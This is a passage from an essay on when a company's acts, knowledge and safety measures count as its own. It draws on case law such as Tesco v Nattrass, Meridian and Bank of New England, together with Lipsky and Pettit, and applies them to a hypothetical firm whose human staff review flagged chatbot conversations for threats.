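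Lord Reid wrote that subordinates carry out orders from above and that "it can make no difference that they are given some measure of discretion", which matters for every employee who uses judgement at work. The prosecutor argued that employers would try harder if they were liable whatever they did. Lord Reid replied that an employer who has done everything possible cannot do more, and that magistrates should not accept a paper scheme with perfunctory enforcement as due diligence. He also did not think the result was unfair to small shopkeepers, because Clement was the small shopkeeper's counterpart and the authorities could have prosecuted him.

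About six weeks after the decision, the MP Charles Fletcher-Cooke complained in Parliament that nobody had expected a large firm to "escape simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The minister replied that the decision had not significantly affected the protection the Act gave.

I think the Lords were right about Tesco, or at least about who decided what. Nobody who ran the company chose to overcharge Mr Coane, and the company had taken some care to prevent it.

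An owner who skips the morning check at their only shop has no one else to blame, but a company with three hundred shops almost always does, because the person who skips the check is too junior to count as the company. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A public inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company that ran it. But the company's prosecution for manslaughter collapsed in 1990, because prosecutors couldn't show that any one person who counted as its directing mind was guilty, and the judge refused to add together the failings of several people.

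### Senior managers in the UK

Parliament has since widened the group of people whose crimes can count as the company's. The first change took effect on 26 December 2023, according to the law firm HSF Kramer in *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 then made it possible for a company to be guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager committed it.

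The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the test to all crimes under the law of England and Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland. Section 250, in force since 29 June 2026, replaces the 2023 provisions. An organisation now commits an offence whenever one of its senior managers does so while "acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority". A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing or organising the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to do so. The organisation is not liable for conduct wholly outside the UK that would not have been an offence if the organisation had done it itself.

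According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the aim is to fit corporate liability to modern companies, "particularly large complex structures". The new route exists alongside the directing-mind test, according to an account on Mondaq, and prosecutors don't have to show that the company authorised or knew about the conduct. It is enough that the manager had general authority to do that type of act, or that people in that position ordinarily do it. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*, adds that a person's real influence over decisions matters more than their job title, and that a company can't use its compliance programme as a defence.

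None of this would obviously have changed the result in *Tesco*. One shop among several hundred is hardly a substantial part of the business, so Clement would probably not be a senior manager, though a regional director might be. The test also still needs one senior person who commits the whole offence, which is what prosecutors lacked in the ferry case. (Parliament dealt with deaths separately in 2007, in an act on corporate manslaughter.)

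Attributing a manager's crime to the company goes wrong most clearly when the manager is working against the company. Osborne Clarke notes that a company may be liable even where it is the victim of the crime. The lawyer Tom McNeill reports in *Corporate crime and the senior manager test* that commentators had warned of unfair and even absurd results, because the proposal did not require the manager to have intended to benefit the organisation. If a finance director uses her power over payments to launder money for a friend at the company's expense, the company has committed the offence too, although it is hard to say that the company decided to.

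### The American rule

In United States federal courts, a company is criminally liable for what any employee does within the scope of the job, whatever their rank, if the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction on this basis in 1909, after its staff had given a customer illegal rebates. The reasoning is that a company that profits from its employees' work should answer for the crimes they commit in doing it, and that it could otherwise escape liability by leaving illegal acts to junior staff.

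In 1972 an appeal court upheld Hilton's conviction under competition law, holding that a company could be guilty even when an employee acted against its policy and his express instructions. Hotels and restaurants in Portland, Oregon, had formed an association to attract conventions, and they agreed to favour suppliers who contributed money to it. The manager of the Hilton there told his purchasing agent to take no part in any boycott. The agent threatened a supplier anyway, and later said he did it because he personally disliked the supplier's representative.

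There may be good reasons for such a rule, since instructions are easy to give and companies can issue them without meaning them. But if the manager meant his instructions, it is false that Hilton decided to threaten the supplier. The rule has no general defence like the one that saved Tesco, though the Justice Department tells its prosecutors to consider a company's compliance programme before charging it. Careful supervision may therefore keep an American company from being charged, but it won't necessarily help at trial.

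### Choosing the rule to fit the statute

The Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from New Zealand, took a different approach in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). Meridian was an investment company in Hong Kong. Its chief investment officer, Koo, and a senior portfolio manager, Ng, joined a scheme to take over a cash-rich New Zealand company and use that company's assets for the schemers' own purposes. They paid for a 49 per cent holding with money under Meridian's management. New Zealand law required anyone with a holding that large to give notice once they knew of it. Meridian gave none, because its board and managing director knew nothing about the shares.

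A lower court had held Meridian liable by describing Koo as its directing mind. Lord Hoffmann thought the label unnecessary. Under the rules of attribution he described, a company's constitution and company law make certain decisions, such as a board resolution, the company's own. Agency and vicarious liability add the acts of employees. Occasionally a statute applies to companies but neither set of rules gives a sensible result, and the court then has to work out whose act or knowledge should count as the company's for the purpose of *that* statute.

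The rule was meant to let the market know quickly who was buying shares. A company could defeat that purpose by having a board that paid no attention to its fund managers. So Koo's knowledge counted as the company's, because he had acquired the shares with its authority. Lord Hoffmann warned against generalising from this. Authorising an employee to drive a lorry, he said, doesn't make the company guilty of manslaughter if the employee kills somebody by driving recklessly.

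A lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), a society of barristers, describes how this opinion displaced the "directing mind" as the standard formula. Attribution can differ even between two claims about the same fraud. In *Bilta v Nazir* (2015), the liquidators of Bilta, an insolvent company, sued directors who had allegedly used it to cheat the tax authority. They also sued a Swiss trading company accused of taking part. The Swiss company argued that the directors' fraud was Bilta's own, so Bilta could not sue over it. The UK Supreme Court refused to attribute the fraud to Bilta in the liquidators' claim, although the tax authority might have been able to attribute it to Bilta in a claim of its own.

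The legal scholar Leow observes that *Meridian* came to stand for a highly context-specific approach. That makes it useful in court but less useful elsewhere. The court treated the company as knowing about shares that two of its employees had bought behind the board's back with misused funds. This makes sense as a way to enforce a duty to disclose, but it would be strange to say in a history of the company that it knew about the shares. And where no statute governs a decision, there is no statutory purpose to guide the answer.

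### Adding up what employees know

Large companies divide information among their staff, so a company may hold all the pieces of a warning even if no single employee does. The main authority for treating those pieces together as the company's knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston. American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough made thirty-one withdrawals above that amount. Each time, he gave one teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received a single bundle of cash. The bank filed no reports until it received a subpoena in 1985.

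The bank was guilty only if it had acted wilfully. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any employee knew within the scope of the job, and that it also knew the sum of what its employees knew. Under this instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communications. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies "compartmentalize knowledge" and shouldn't be able to plead ignorance as a result.

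Besides knowledge, the jury had to find that the bank had acted wilfully. This required either an employee's deliberate failure to report or "flagrant organizational indifference" to the bank's duties. On indifference, the judge told the jurors to consider what the bank had done to inform its staff and check on them. They could also treat its inaction after it learned that McDonough was under investigation as evidence of its earlier attitude. The jury acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers but convicted the bank.

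Pooling was probably not essential to that result. The bank had told all branch managers and head tellers in an internal memo to report multiple transactions, and a teller testified that one of the head tellers had knowingly let a withdrawal go unreported because McDonough was "a good customer". Later courts have been wary of pooling. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected it as a way of proving that a contractor had knowingly defrauded the government. The High Court of Australia had set a similar limit long before, in a customs case against a film company. The offence required a forbidden act done with intent to defraud, and the court held that one employee's act could not be combined with the intent of another who had nothing to do with it.

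The doctrine is weakest where the pieces of information mean little until somebody puts them together. Suppose one reviewer knows that a user hates a former colleague, a second knows where she works, and a third knows that he has asked when the building empties. Their combined knowledge doesn't include the conclusion that he is planning to attack her, because nobody has drawn it. In the bank's case the pieces were parts of a rule, and the rule followed from them, but a danger usually has to be inferred.

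### Culture and systems

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company's liability depends more directly on the organisation itself. If an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, a court must attribute that state of mind to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Prosecutors can prove this by showing that the board or a senior manager committed or authorised it. If they rely on a senior manager, the company has a defence of due diligence. Prosecutors can also show that the company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that it failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either throughout the company or in the part of it where the conduct occurred.

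This covers a company that never orders a crime but pays bonuses that employees can earn only by committing one. Awkwardly, a court may convict a company of an offence that requires intention on proof that it failed to maintain a culture of compliance, although that failure sounds like negligence. And because the culture of one part of the company is enough, the bad habits of a single night shift could lead a court to attribute to the company an intention that everyone else who works there would be appalled by.

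Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, argues that a company's systems, policies and practices show what it intends, a theory she calls systems intentionality. She thinks a court should ask what a given system tends to bring about, and what anyone operating it that way would have to know, instead of searching for a guilty executive. Her theory resembles French's view that a firm's procedures and policies supply its reasons, but Bant considers how the company works in practice as well as its organization charts.

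*Productivity Partners v ACCC*, which Australia's High Court decided in 2024, fits the theory well. A college whose students paid with government loans had two checks on its recruiters. It phoned applicants to confirm that they were suitable and wanted to enrol, and it withdrew students before they became liable for fees if they had not taken part in their course. After the college dropped both checks, enrolments and revenue rose, and many students ended up with debts for courses they never began. Courts held that the college had acted unconscionably. One can tell what the changed system was suited to do without knowing what any executive privately hoped.

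Systems can also have effects that nobody wanted. The three-line summary form at the flagged-account company regularly leaves out important details, but it would be odd to infer that the company intends to hide them. Bant can reply that the company's response is part of the evidence. If it keeps the form after several complaints about missing addresses, it becomes hard to call the omissions accidental. The theory is still less helpful for a single improvised decision, which may not belong to any system.

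### Four cases

The differences between the tests are clearest when they are applied to the same facts. Suppose a statute makes it a crime to knowingly leave a serious threat unreported, or to disable a system for detecting such threats.

In the first case, the executives' rule forbids calls to the police unless a user names a date and a place, and the manager obeys it even though he can see that the threat is serious. In the second, a reviewer closes a flag to shorten her queue, although the handbook required her to escalate it. In the third, an engineer turns off the threat-detection software without permission because it slows the chatbot. A week later, the executives learn all of this and tell him to leave the software off. In the fourth, three employees each know one part of the warning about the former colleague.

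| Test | Manager obeys | Reviewer breaks the rule | Executives approve a breach | Three hold pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority and role | Company's act | Not authorised | Company's act from the start | Company may know each fact, but not the conclusion |
| Directing mind | The rule is the company's, but the manager's knowledge is not | Not the company's | Company's from the approval on | Company does not know |
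| UK senior manager | Only if an executive commits the whole offence | Not the company's | Company's from the approval on | Company does not know |
| American rule | Company's act | Company's, if she meant partly to benefit it | Company's before any approval | Needs pooling |
| *Meridian* | Probably the company's | Company's, if the statute would otherwise fail | Company's, perhaps before approval | Depends on the statute's purpose |
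| Pooled knowledge | Company knows what he knows | Company knows what she knows | Company knows what he did from the first day | Company knows the facts, perhaps the danger |
| Corporate culture | Company's, because of the rule | Only if the culture encouraged or tolerated it | Approval is evidence of tolerance | Only if the culture led to the silence |
| Bant's systems | Company's, because of the rule | Only if the system tends to produce such closures | Company's from the approval on, earlier if approval is routine | Depends on why the pieces stayed apart |

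The obedient manager is a surprisingly hard case for the directing-mind test. The executives had not heard of this man when they made the rule, and the manager, who had read the file, is too junior for his knowledge to count as the company's. A company could therefore give an order that guarantees the offence and still lack the knowledge the offence requires. Anyone who thinks the company plainly failed to report the threat has a reason to prefer a test that looks at its rules.

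If the bonus scheme pays the reviewer more for every flag she closes, her choice is partly the company's under the culture and systems tests, though not under the directing-mind test. If she is simply tired and wants to go home, the culture and systems tests don't make her choice the company's either.

### Where moral and legal attribution should part

Lord Hoffmann wrote in *Meridian* that "there is in fact no such thing as the company as such", only the rules of attribution. List and Pettit would disagree, but he was describing what courts do. A court attributes an act to a company to compensate somebody, deter a practice or make a disclosure rule work. It may have good reasons to do so even when the company never chose the act, so its ruling doesn't establish whose decision the act was.

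For moral purposes, the better evidence is what the company's rules, real practices and authorised decisions favoured. If Hilton's instructions were sincere, then by that standard it did not decide to threaten anybody, though we could still blame it for supervising its purchasing agent badly. The ferry company can deserve blame despite its acquittal if the carelessness came from the way it ran its ships, even though no single director was guilty of manslaughter.

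When knowledge of a danger is scattered among employees, it is morally more accurate to say that the company *could* have known about the danger than that it knew. That doesn't necessarily excuse the company, because Pettit's conditions require access to the evidence, and a company that holds all three pieces has that access. The company is like the manager who never opened the file, and how much blame it deserves depends on why nobody put the pieces together. It deserves much more blame if it kept its teams apart to avoid awkward discoveries than if it had no reason to expect a connection.

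Ratification, a company's later approval of an employee's act, should not be backdated, even though agency law might treat the act as authorized from the start. When the executives tell the engineer to leave the software off, the company becomes responsible for keeping it off and for the harm that follows, but the decision to switch it off a week earlier was not the company's. The exception is a company whose staff have learned that such breaches are always approved. There the engineer had good reason to expect permission, and the executives' habit of granting it was already part of how the company made decisions.

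The law can depart quite freely from moral attribution when the only consequence is a duty to pay compensation or file a notice. It should stay closer to it when convicting a company of a crime that requires knowledge or intention, because such a conviction publicly condemns the company for what it knew or meant. *Meridian* is easy to defend, since failing to give notice of a shareholding carries little of that condemnation. A rule that convicts a company of fraud is harder to defend when a senior manager committed the fraud against the company itself.

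## Whether a safety measure that rests on staff discretion is the firm's own

A company's rules, practices and authorised decisions show what it favoured, but they show much less when the company has left a choice to its staff. The handbook at the flagged-account company says that a reviewer may refer a flag to the manager, ban the user or close the flag. Whichever she picks, she has done something the company allows. Suppose the company also tells the public that it keeps people safe because trained staff look at every flagged conversation. If some of those staff take threats seriously and others don't, it isn't obvious that the company is the one keeping anybody safe. (OpenAI's decision about referring the Tumbler Ridge account to the police raises the same question about a real company.)

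### Why the measure might be the company's

A company can carry out a safety measure only through people, and it chooses those people, trains them and decides which choices to leave to them. If it leaves a choice open because a reviewer's judgement is better or cheaper than any rule it could write, it is relying on her judgement for its own purposes, so it would be odd for the company to disown that judgement afterwards.

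Even Velasquez would accept that companies act only through people, but this does little by itself to show that a particular employee's act is the company's own. A company acts through its reviewers, for example, but if one of them sells users' addresses to a stalker, the sale is not the company's act.

The company's choice of staff is better evidence, although choosing who decides isn't the same as choosing what they decide. A government appoints a judge because it trusts her to decide cases, but when she sends a burglar to prison, nobody attributes that decision to the minister who appointed her. The comparison is imperfect, because a minister may not correct a judge's rulings, whereas a company can tell a reviewer that she has been closing too many flags. The power to correct her connects the company to her decisions more closely than hiring her did, at least if someone uses it.

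Hiring counts for more when a company selects people for how they will use their discretion. A company that recruits former emergency call handlers because they can tell a serious threat from a rant has contributed to every good referral they make, while one that takes whoever an agency has free has not. Similarly, leaving the choice to staff counts for more if someone considered a rule and decided that judgement would work better than if nobody got round to writing one.

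### Why it might be the reviewer's

Suppose again that a reviewer who always escalated threats against named people resigns, and the calls to the police stop. The company's handbook, budget and public promises stayed the same, so the calls stopped because she left. On this argument, she deserves the credit for the earlier calls.

But the cause of a difference between two results isn't the whole cause of either result. If one surgeon at a hospital loses fewer patients than another, the difference may be due entirely to the surgeons, though neither could have operated without the hospital's nurses and blood bank. Similarly, the reviewer could not have escalated anything without software that flagged the conversation and a manager to read her summary. She deserves the credit for doing better than her successor, but not necessarily all the credit for the calls.

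A company can make a single safety decision without having a standing safety measure. Under both Ludwig's account of proxies and the law of agency, when a reviewer refers a man to the manager and the manager, who has the authority, phones the police, the company has reported the man. But that one report doesn't show that the company has a measure for protecting people from such men, just as giving up a seat on the bus once doesn't show that someone is considerate. So a discretionary act can be the company's even if its staff, not the company, make such acts reliable.

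### Lipsky on what the front line does

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied a similar problem in public services. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal with the public directly and have considerable discretion in how they do it. They are supposed to respond to each person individually, but their classes and caseloads are too large, so they invent routines. A teacher learns to manage a classroom instead of teaching each child, and a police officer learns to sort confrontations into types. Lipsky argued that these routines and everyday decisions effectively become the agency's policy. According to a summary by the book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, together they can divert a policy from its intended direction.

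On this view, if the company's reviewers close nearly every flag that doesn't mention a date, the company has a policy of ignoring vague threats, whatever the handbook permits. That seems to make the reviewers' discretion the company's. But Lipsky was explaining what people in the same job tend to do under the same pressures. His explanation doesn't cover a reviewer who stays late to read whole conversations when nobody else does. It gives a reason to attribute the common routine to the company, but not that reviewer's extra work.

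Lipsky wrote about public agencies, whose managers often can't set their own budgets. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka notes on the book site Rorotoko that front-line staff take the blame first, although the public largely created the constraints they work under. In a company, the executives who assign the work usually also decide how many people will do it, so they have less of an excuse. The Russell Sage Foundation adds that public managers have found ways to bring front-line work closer to an agency's goals. If managers could change a routine but leave it alone for years, it is hard to describe the routine as merely something their staff happen to do.

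### Pettit on robust goods

Pettit's conditions for corporate responsibility are about the capacity to judge and choose, but he has a separate theory that bears on reliance. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), he argues that some goods require a person to provide a benefit in a range of possible circumstances as well as the actual ones. Someone who helps you only while it is convenient may help you as much as a friend would, but he isn't a friend. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit uses Ibsen's *A Doll's House* to make the same point about freedom. Nora's husband lets her do almost anything she likes, but he could forbid it whenever he chose, so Pettit thinks she isn't free.

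The town's police have a similar interest in the company's referrals. They want to know that warnings will keep coming after a reviewer resigns or has a bad week. Robustness isn't all that matters, since a life saved by one unusually careful reviewer is worth as much as a life saved by a dependable system. But a company that says it has a safety measure is claiming that the measure will keep working, as well as that it has worked so far.

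No company could keep its referrals going through every imaginable disaster, just as no friend would help in every imaginable situation. But we can reasonably ask whether a measure would survive resignations, holidays, busy periods and a new manager. A reviewer who took the job to protect the man would defeat most systems, so a measure's failure in that case is little evidence of whose measure it was.

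### Five questions

Lipsky's and Pettit's ideas, together with what courts examine in workplace accident cases, suggest five questions about any safety measure that relies on discretion. Neither Lipsky nor Pettit proposed these questions as a test.

1. Did the firm assign the task?
2. Did it give reasons or criteria for the choice?
3. Did it supply the time and power to act?
4. Would the result survive an ordinary change of staff?
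5. Does the firm correct bad uses of the discretion?

A safety measure is the firm's own only if the firm assigned it to staff, which excludes good deeds that nobody asked for. A cleaner who sees a threat on an unlocked screen and rings the police may save a life, but the call is not a company safety measure because the company never gave cleaners the task of looking for threats.

Criteria matter because the word "may" only gives a reviewer permission, not a reason to prefer one course to another. Even a loose criterion can give her a reason. "Refer the account if someone could be badly hurt, and refer it when in doubt" leaves a lot to her judgement, but if she follows it, she acts for a reason that the company supplied. A criterion like this removes most of the difficulty that French's theory had with a manager whose handbook favoured neither course.

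Good criteria don't help much if a reviewer has ninety seconds per flag and earns a bonus for closing them. Staff may also lack the authority to act, for instance if a manager needs a vice-president's permission to phone the police and no vice-president answers at night. Some people will get the job done anyway, by working unpaid hours or calling the police without permission, but the credit for that belongs to them rather than the firm.

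Discretion is pointless if every reviewer must reach the same verdict, and two competent reviewers will sometimes disagree about whether a man is venting. After a change of staff, somebody competent should still consider each serious case by the company's criteria, and similar cases should still get roughly similar treatment. A few disagreements over borderline cases are compatible with this, but it is a problem if one reviewer refers nearly every serious case and another refers almost none.

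A company keeps a result stable by correcting mistakes. A supervisor might read a sample of closed flags each week, discuss the bad closures with the reviewers, and rewrite the criteria if several people have made the same mistake. But if the supervisor speaks to reviewers only when they refer too many accounts, the company has a measure for keeping the queue short rather than a safety measure.

The answers don't add up to a score out of five. If ten retired nurses happen to apply for the reviewers' jobs and more are always waiting, the referrals may continue through any number of resignations, but the company has done nothing to bring that about. A stable result is the company's achievement only if its criteria, resources or corrections help to explain the stability. A company might also provide all three and still find that its referrals collapse when one person leaves, in which case it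 has tried to have a measure of its own and mostly failed.

A company that gives its staff no criteria and checks nothing can't take credit for the threats they catch, but it can still be to blame for having no protection of its own. Whoever sets up a dangerous service and leaves it to chance whether anyone notices a threat is responsible for that omission. The test therefore doesn't reward negligence, since it only determines whose protection it was.

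### Ten reviewers

Some invented numbers make the staff-change question more exact. Ten reviewers share 1,000 serious cases a year equally. Two of them escalate 90% of theirs, and the other eight escalate 20%. The average is

(2 × 90% + 8 × 20%) ÷ 10 = 34%.

If the careful two leave and their successors behave like the rest, the average falls to 20%. The table also gives two versions of a rule that brings everyone up to 70%. One version fixes exactly which cases to escalate, while the other sets a minimum and lets reviewers escalate more.

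| | Escalated from the careful pair's 200 cases | Escalated from the other 800 cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present staff | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| Careful pair replaced | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Rule fixes the cases | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Rule sets a minimum | 180 | 560 | 740 |

Last year, 34% of serious threats reached the manager, but 14 of those percentage points depended on two people staying in their jobs. The 34% figure therefore overstates what the company had secured. If the two would be replaced by people like the other eight, 20% better describes the company's own measure.

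That "if" needs checking, because the company also hired the two careful reviewers. Suppose each new recruit has a one-in-five chance of being careful. The long-run average is then 34% after all. But each careful reviewer among the ten adds seven points to a base of 20%. About 11% of the time there would be none, and the company would escalate only one serious case in five. It would escalate more than half only with five or more careful reviewers, which would happen about 3% of the time. So the company couldn't promise 34% for next year, even if it could claim that as its average over many years.

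Lipsky's account gives a further reason to treat the 20% escalation rate as the company's. When eight people read different conversations and all escalate about one serious case in five, they are probably responding to something they share, such as the time limit or the bonus. The careful pair work under the same conditions and resist them, which shows that nobody is forcing the other eight to close serious flags. The company can therefore be responsible for the low rate while the eight still bear some blame.

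The fixed rule more than doubles the escalations, and replacing the pair no longer changes the total. But it also stops the pair from escalating 40 cases they would have caught on their own. The minimum still lets them escalate those 40. If the pair then leave, the rate drops from 74% to 70%, so only four points depend on them. Either way, the 70% is the company's only if reviewers follow the rule, and someone has to check that they do.

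### A careless employee and a sound system

English judges have had to decide whether a company can rely on its safety system as a defence when one of its staff was careless. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the safety of their employees and anyone else the business affects. If the business has exposed somebody to a risk, it is guilty unless it proves that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent this. Three appeals in the 1990s tested that defence, and the last, *R v Nelson Group Services* (1998) in the Court of Appeal, reviews the other two.

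In *Regina v British Steel Plc* (1995), two men were moving a heavy section of steel platform at the company's Sheffield plant. They supplied only their labour, and a British Steel engineer was supposed to plan and supervise the job. The work was unsafe, and the section fell on one of them and killed him. According to *Health & safety prosecutions* (McNeill, 2022), the prosecution accepted that the engineer was properly qualified and that the company was entitled to rely on him. Expert witnesses, one of them a former principal inspector at the safety regulator, said British Steel could not have done more as a company.

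The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. It held that the company was liable even if its senior managers had delegated the job to a competent person, because otherwise large companies could avoid liability for most dangerous work. The trial judge had regarded the breach as technical and fined British Steel £100. The appeal judges called the fine derisory but had no power to raise it.

For this job, British Steel's safety system was largely the engineer himself. The company's precaution was to have him plan and supervise the work, and he did it badly. Holding the company responsible would seem harsh if it had had a sound system that he failed to follow.

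In *Gateway*, a manager at one of the company's supermarkets died after falling through an open trapdoor in the floor of a lift control room. Staff regularly went there to free the lift by hand because it kept sticking, but head office didn't know. According to the LCCSA's *R v Gateway Foodmarkets Ltd* (1996), a digest from a London solicitors' association, the court held that the company could be liable even if the failure was not at head office. The relevant precautions were those taken "by the company or on its behalf", and the people running the shop had failed to take them.

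The court left open what would happen if only a more junior employee had been careless. McNeill adds that the court allowed an exception for the rare employee "on a frolic of his own", provided that nobody else had failed to take reasonable precautions. The manager's death was not such a case, because freeing the lift by hand was a regular habit and part of how the shop worked, even though no policy mentioned it.

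*Nelson* raised the case of a careless junior employee. The company had between 800 and 900 gas fitters and its own training centre. Its fitters installed a cooker at a house in Petersfield and left a pipe joint leaking. At a house in Swindon, a fitter disconnected a dangerous gas fire and left the pipe uncapped. The prosecution accepted that the fitters had proper training, certificates, instructions and equipment. Juries convicted the company in both cases.

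The Court of Appeal held that a fitter's carelessness doesn't by itself prevent the company from proving that it had done everything reasonably practicable. The company must show that it gave the fitter suitable skills and instruction, a safe way of working, adequate supervision and safe equipment. The court thought this was enough to protect the public, since fitters can be prosecuted for their own mistakes.

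The court quashed the Swindon conviction because the judge had in effect told the jurors that if the fitter left the pipe open, the defence failed. It upheld the Petersfield conviction, where the jury had properly considered the defence and rejected it. Good training could therefore support Nelson's defence but didn't guarantee an acquittal. Prosecutors had also charged one of the two Petersfield fitters, but that case failed because they couldn't establish which fitter had broken the rules. The company was still guilty, so a court can find a company's precautions inadequate without identifying the person who made the mistake.

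A 1999 regulation seemed to reverse *Nelson*. Mondaq's *Health and safety at work* quotes it as denying employers a defence "by reason of any act or default of an employee". But the Court of Appeal kept the defence open in 2006, in the case of HTM, a traffic-management company. Two of its employees had died after the mobile lighting tower they were moving touched a power line. HTM could try to persuade a jury that the accident was purely the employees' fault. Law firm CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* says evidence of safe systems, training and instructions could support the defence. McNeill still thinks companies have a realistic chance of acquittal only in exceptional circumstances.

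The three decisions are fairly consistent if one considers the careless person's job. British Steel's engineer and Gateway's shop managers were supposed to take precautions for other people, whereas Nelson's fitters were doing the work that the company's precautions were meant to make safe. Nelson's barrister relied on *Tesco v Nattrass* to propose a similar distinction, but the court found *Tesco* of no direct help and left reasonable practicability to the jury. The distinction is still useful for the reviewers. If nobody looks at a flag after a reviewer closes it, she is in the engineer's position, and her carelessness is a failure of the company's only precaution. If a supervisor checks a good sample of closures, she is closer to a fitter.

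Judges also consider how far a failure extends through a company when they set fines. *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014) concerned a nuclear company that had installed machines to separate radioactive waste from ordinary rubbish. Nobody had set one kind of detector correctly, so it always showed zero. Staff discovered this by chance during a training exercise, after four bags of radioactive waste had gone to a landfill site. The sentencing judge blamed a lax and rather complacent custom within the company, for which senior managers shared responsibility, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

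In Network Rail's case, a train had hit a car at a farm crossing in Suffolk and left a ten-year-old boy with severe brain damage. Staff had assessed the crossing four times between 2000 and 2009. In 2003 the assessor concluded that it wasn't safe, but the company didn't install a telephone there until after the accident in 2010. The judges called the failures serious and persistent, but found that they were "at lower operational levels" and that senior management had not specifically failed.

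Network Rail seems to fare worse on the five questions. The company did nothing after one assessor used his judgement well. When later assessors judged badly, neither their superiors nor the company's computer system detected the inconsistency. This failure to correct is hard to attribute to any one assessor. The judges partly recognised this when they said that Network Rail's record of offences at other crossings reflected on its senior managers. The Sentencing Council's guideline for judges in England and Wales also treats ignoring employees' concerns, or letting breaches continue for a long time, as signs of high culpability.

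### Credit for the system and blame for the person

A company that stops a dangerous user may announce that its safeguards worked. When it misses one, it may say that an employee made an error of judgement. Sometimes both statements are fair, as when the handbook requires a reviewer to escalate every threat against a named person. The company can then take credit when she escalates a threat, and say the mistake was hers if she closes one instead.

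If the handbook says only that she may escalate, the company has no such excuse. It permitted both courses and gave no reason to prefer either, so it is as closely connected to the flag she closed as to the one she referred, and it can claim both decisions or neither. A company that advertises its 340 escalations as the work of its review process should therefore say the same of the 660 serious cases that were not escalated. If it blames individual reviewers for those cases, it should credit the two careful reviewers by name for their 180 escalations.

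A company is in a better position if it gives its reviewers criteria. If it told them to refer serious dangers, gave them enough time and checked their decisions, it can fairly say that a reviewer who closed an obviously serious flag departed from its measure. But it needs evidence that it did these things before the failure. It can't decide afterwards that optional wording in its handbook meant "must".

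Employees can be inconsistent in the opposite direction, taking credit for good decisions and blaming their working conditions for bad ones. In the acknowledgments to the 2010 edition of his book, Lipsky recalled public-sector workers who told him that reading it had made them feel better, because they now saw that their difficulties came partly from the structure of their jobs. Most of them were probably right. But the ninety-second limit doesn't explain why a reviewer closed a flag she had read to the end and understood.

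Regulators can also prefer one explanation before they have looked at the evidence. McNeill quotes guidance in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, calls blaming individuals "ultimately fruitless" and says that accidents almost inevitably result from failures of management, organisation or planning. McNeill defends companies for a living, but his complaint is a good one. If investigators assume that reasonable management always prevents accidents, they will take every accident as proof that management was unreasonable, and no company could ever show that its system was sound. The remedy is to judge the system partly by how it handled cases in which nothing went wrong. HSE's *Proceeding against employees HSWA s7* says that employees must still take reasonable care of other people, whatever their employer's obligations are.

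### When stricter rules make safety worse

Replacing staff discretion with strict rules would make protection depend less on who is on shift, but rules can miss the cases that matter. The executives' rule about dates and places would have prevented a call about a man who gave neither, however alarming the rest of his messages were. When the oil platform Piper Alpha burned in the North Sea in 1988, workers were supposed to gather in the accommodation block and wait for evacuation. Many who did so died there from smoke, while others survived because they ignored the procedure and got into the sea.

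A rule can also catch a larger number of serious cases and still leave people less safe. Suppose the 1,000 serious cases arrive among 20,000 flags. At present, reviewers refer 340 of the serious cases and 1% of the 19,000 harmless ones, which gives the managers 530 files to read. The company then introduces the 70% rule. It is less selective than the reviewers' judgement, so it refers 700 serious cases and 5% of the harmless ones, a total of 1,650 files. If the managers still have time for only 530 and can't tell in advance which ones are serious, they will read about 225 serious cases, a third fewer than before. They would need to read about 800 files to see as many serious cases as they did without the rule.

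If the company hires enough managers to read all 1,650 files, the rule more than doubles the number of serious cases they see. But the executives can't judge the rule by its effect on the reviewers alone, because it may only shift the shortage of time from the reviewers to the managers.

The safety consultant Terry Mathis, in EHS Today's *Managing Safety* (2012), argues that writing a rule for every contingency brings diminishing returns because workers couldn't absorb so many. He recommends that supervisors enforce a limited set of mandatory rules and coach people to do better than the rules require. His column offers no data, and companies pay him for such advice, but the suggestion fits the reviewer example, in which the minimum rule did better than the fixed one. Staff also tend to regain discretion wherever a rule needs interpreting. For example, a reviewer who wants to go home can decide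 that "my old boss" isn't a name.

A safety measure can be the firm's own without being good. The rule about dates and places would survive any change of staff, and a company that trained its reviewers in it and corrected every departure from it would easily pass all five questions. But that company would also have decided to ignore everyone who threatened to hurt somebody without saying when or where.

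## How responsibility is divided between the firm and its members

Suppose again that the manager obeys the executives' rule about dates and places and doesn't call the police, although the man's file frightens him. The man then attacks his former colleague. The manager's lawyer says the company is to blame, and the manager isn't, because the rule was the company's. The company's lawyer answers that the manager is to blame because he could see the danger. Both lawyers assume that there is a fixed amount of blame for the attack, so the more one party bears, the less the other does.

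If a court awards the victim £100,000, the more the company pays, the less the manager has to. Blame isn't split this way. A burglar who recruits a partner doesn't become half as guilty, because how much blame he deserves depends on what he did, what he knew and what else he could have done.

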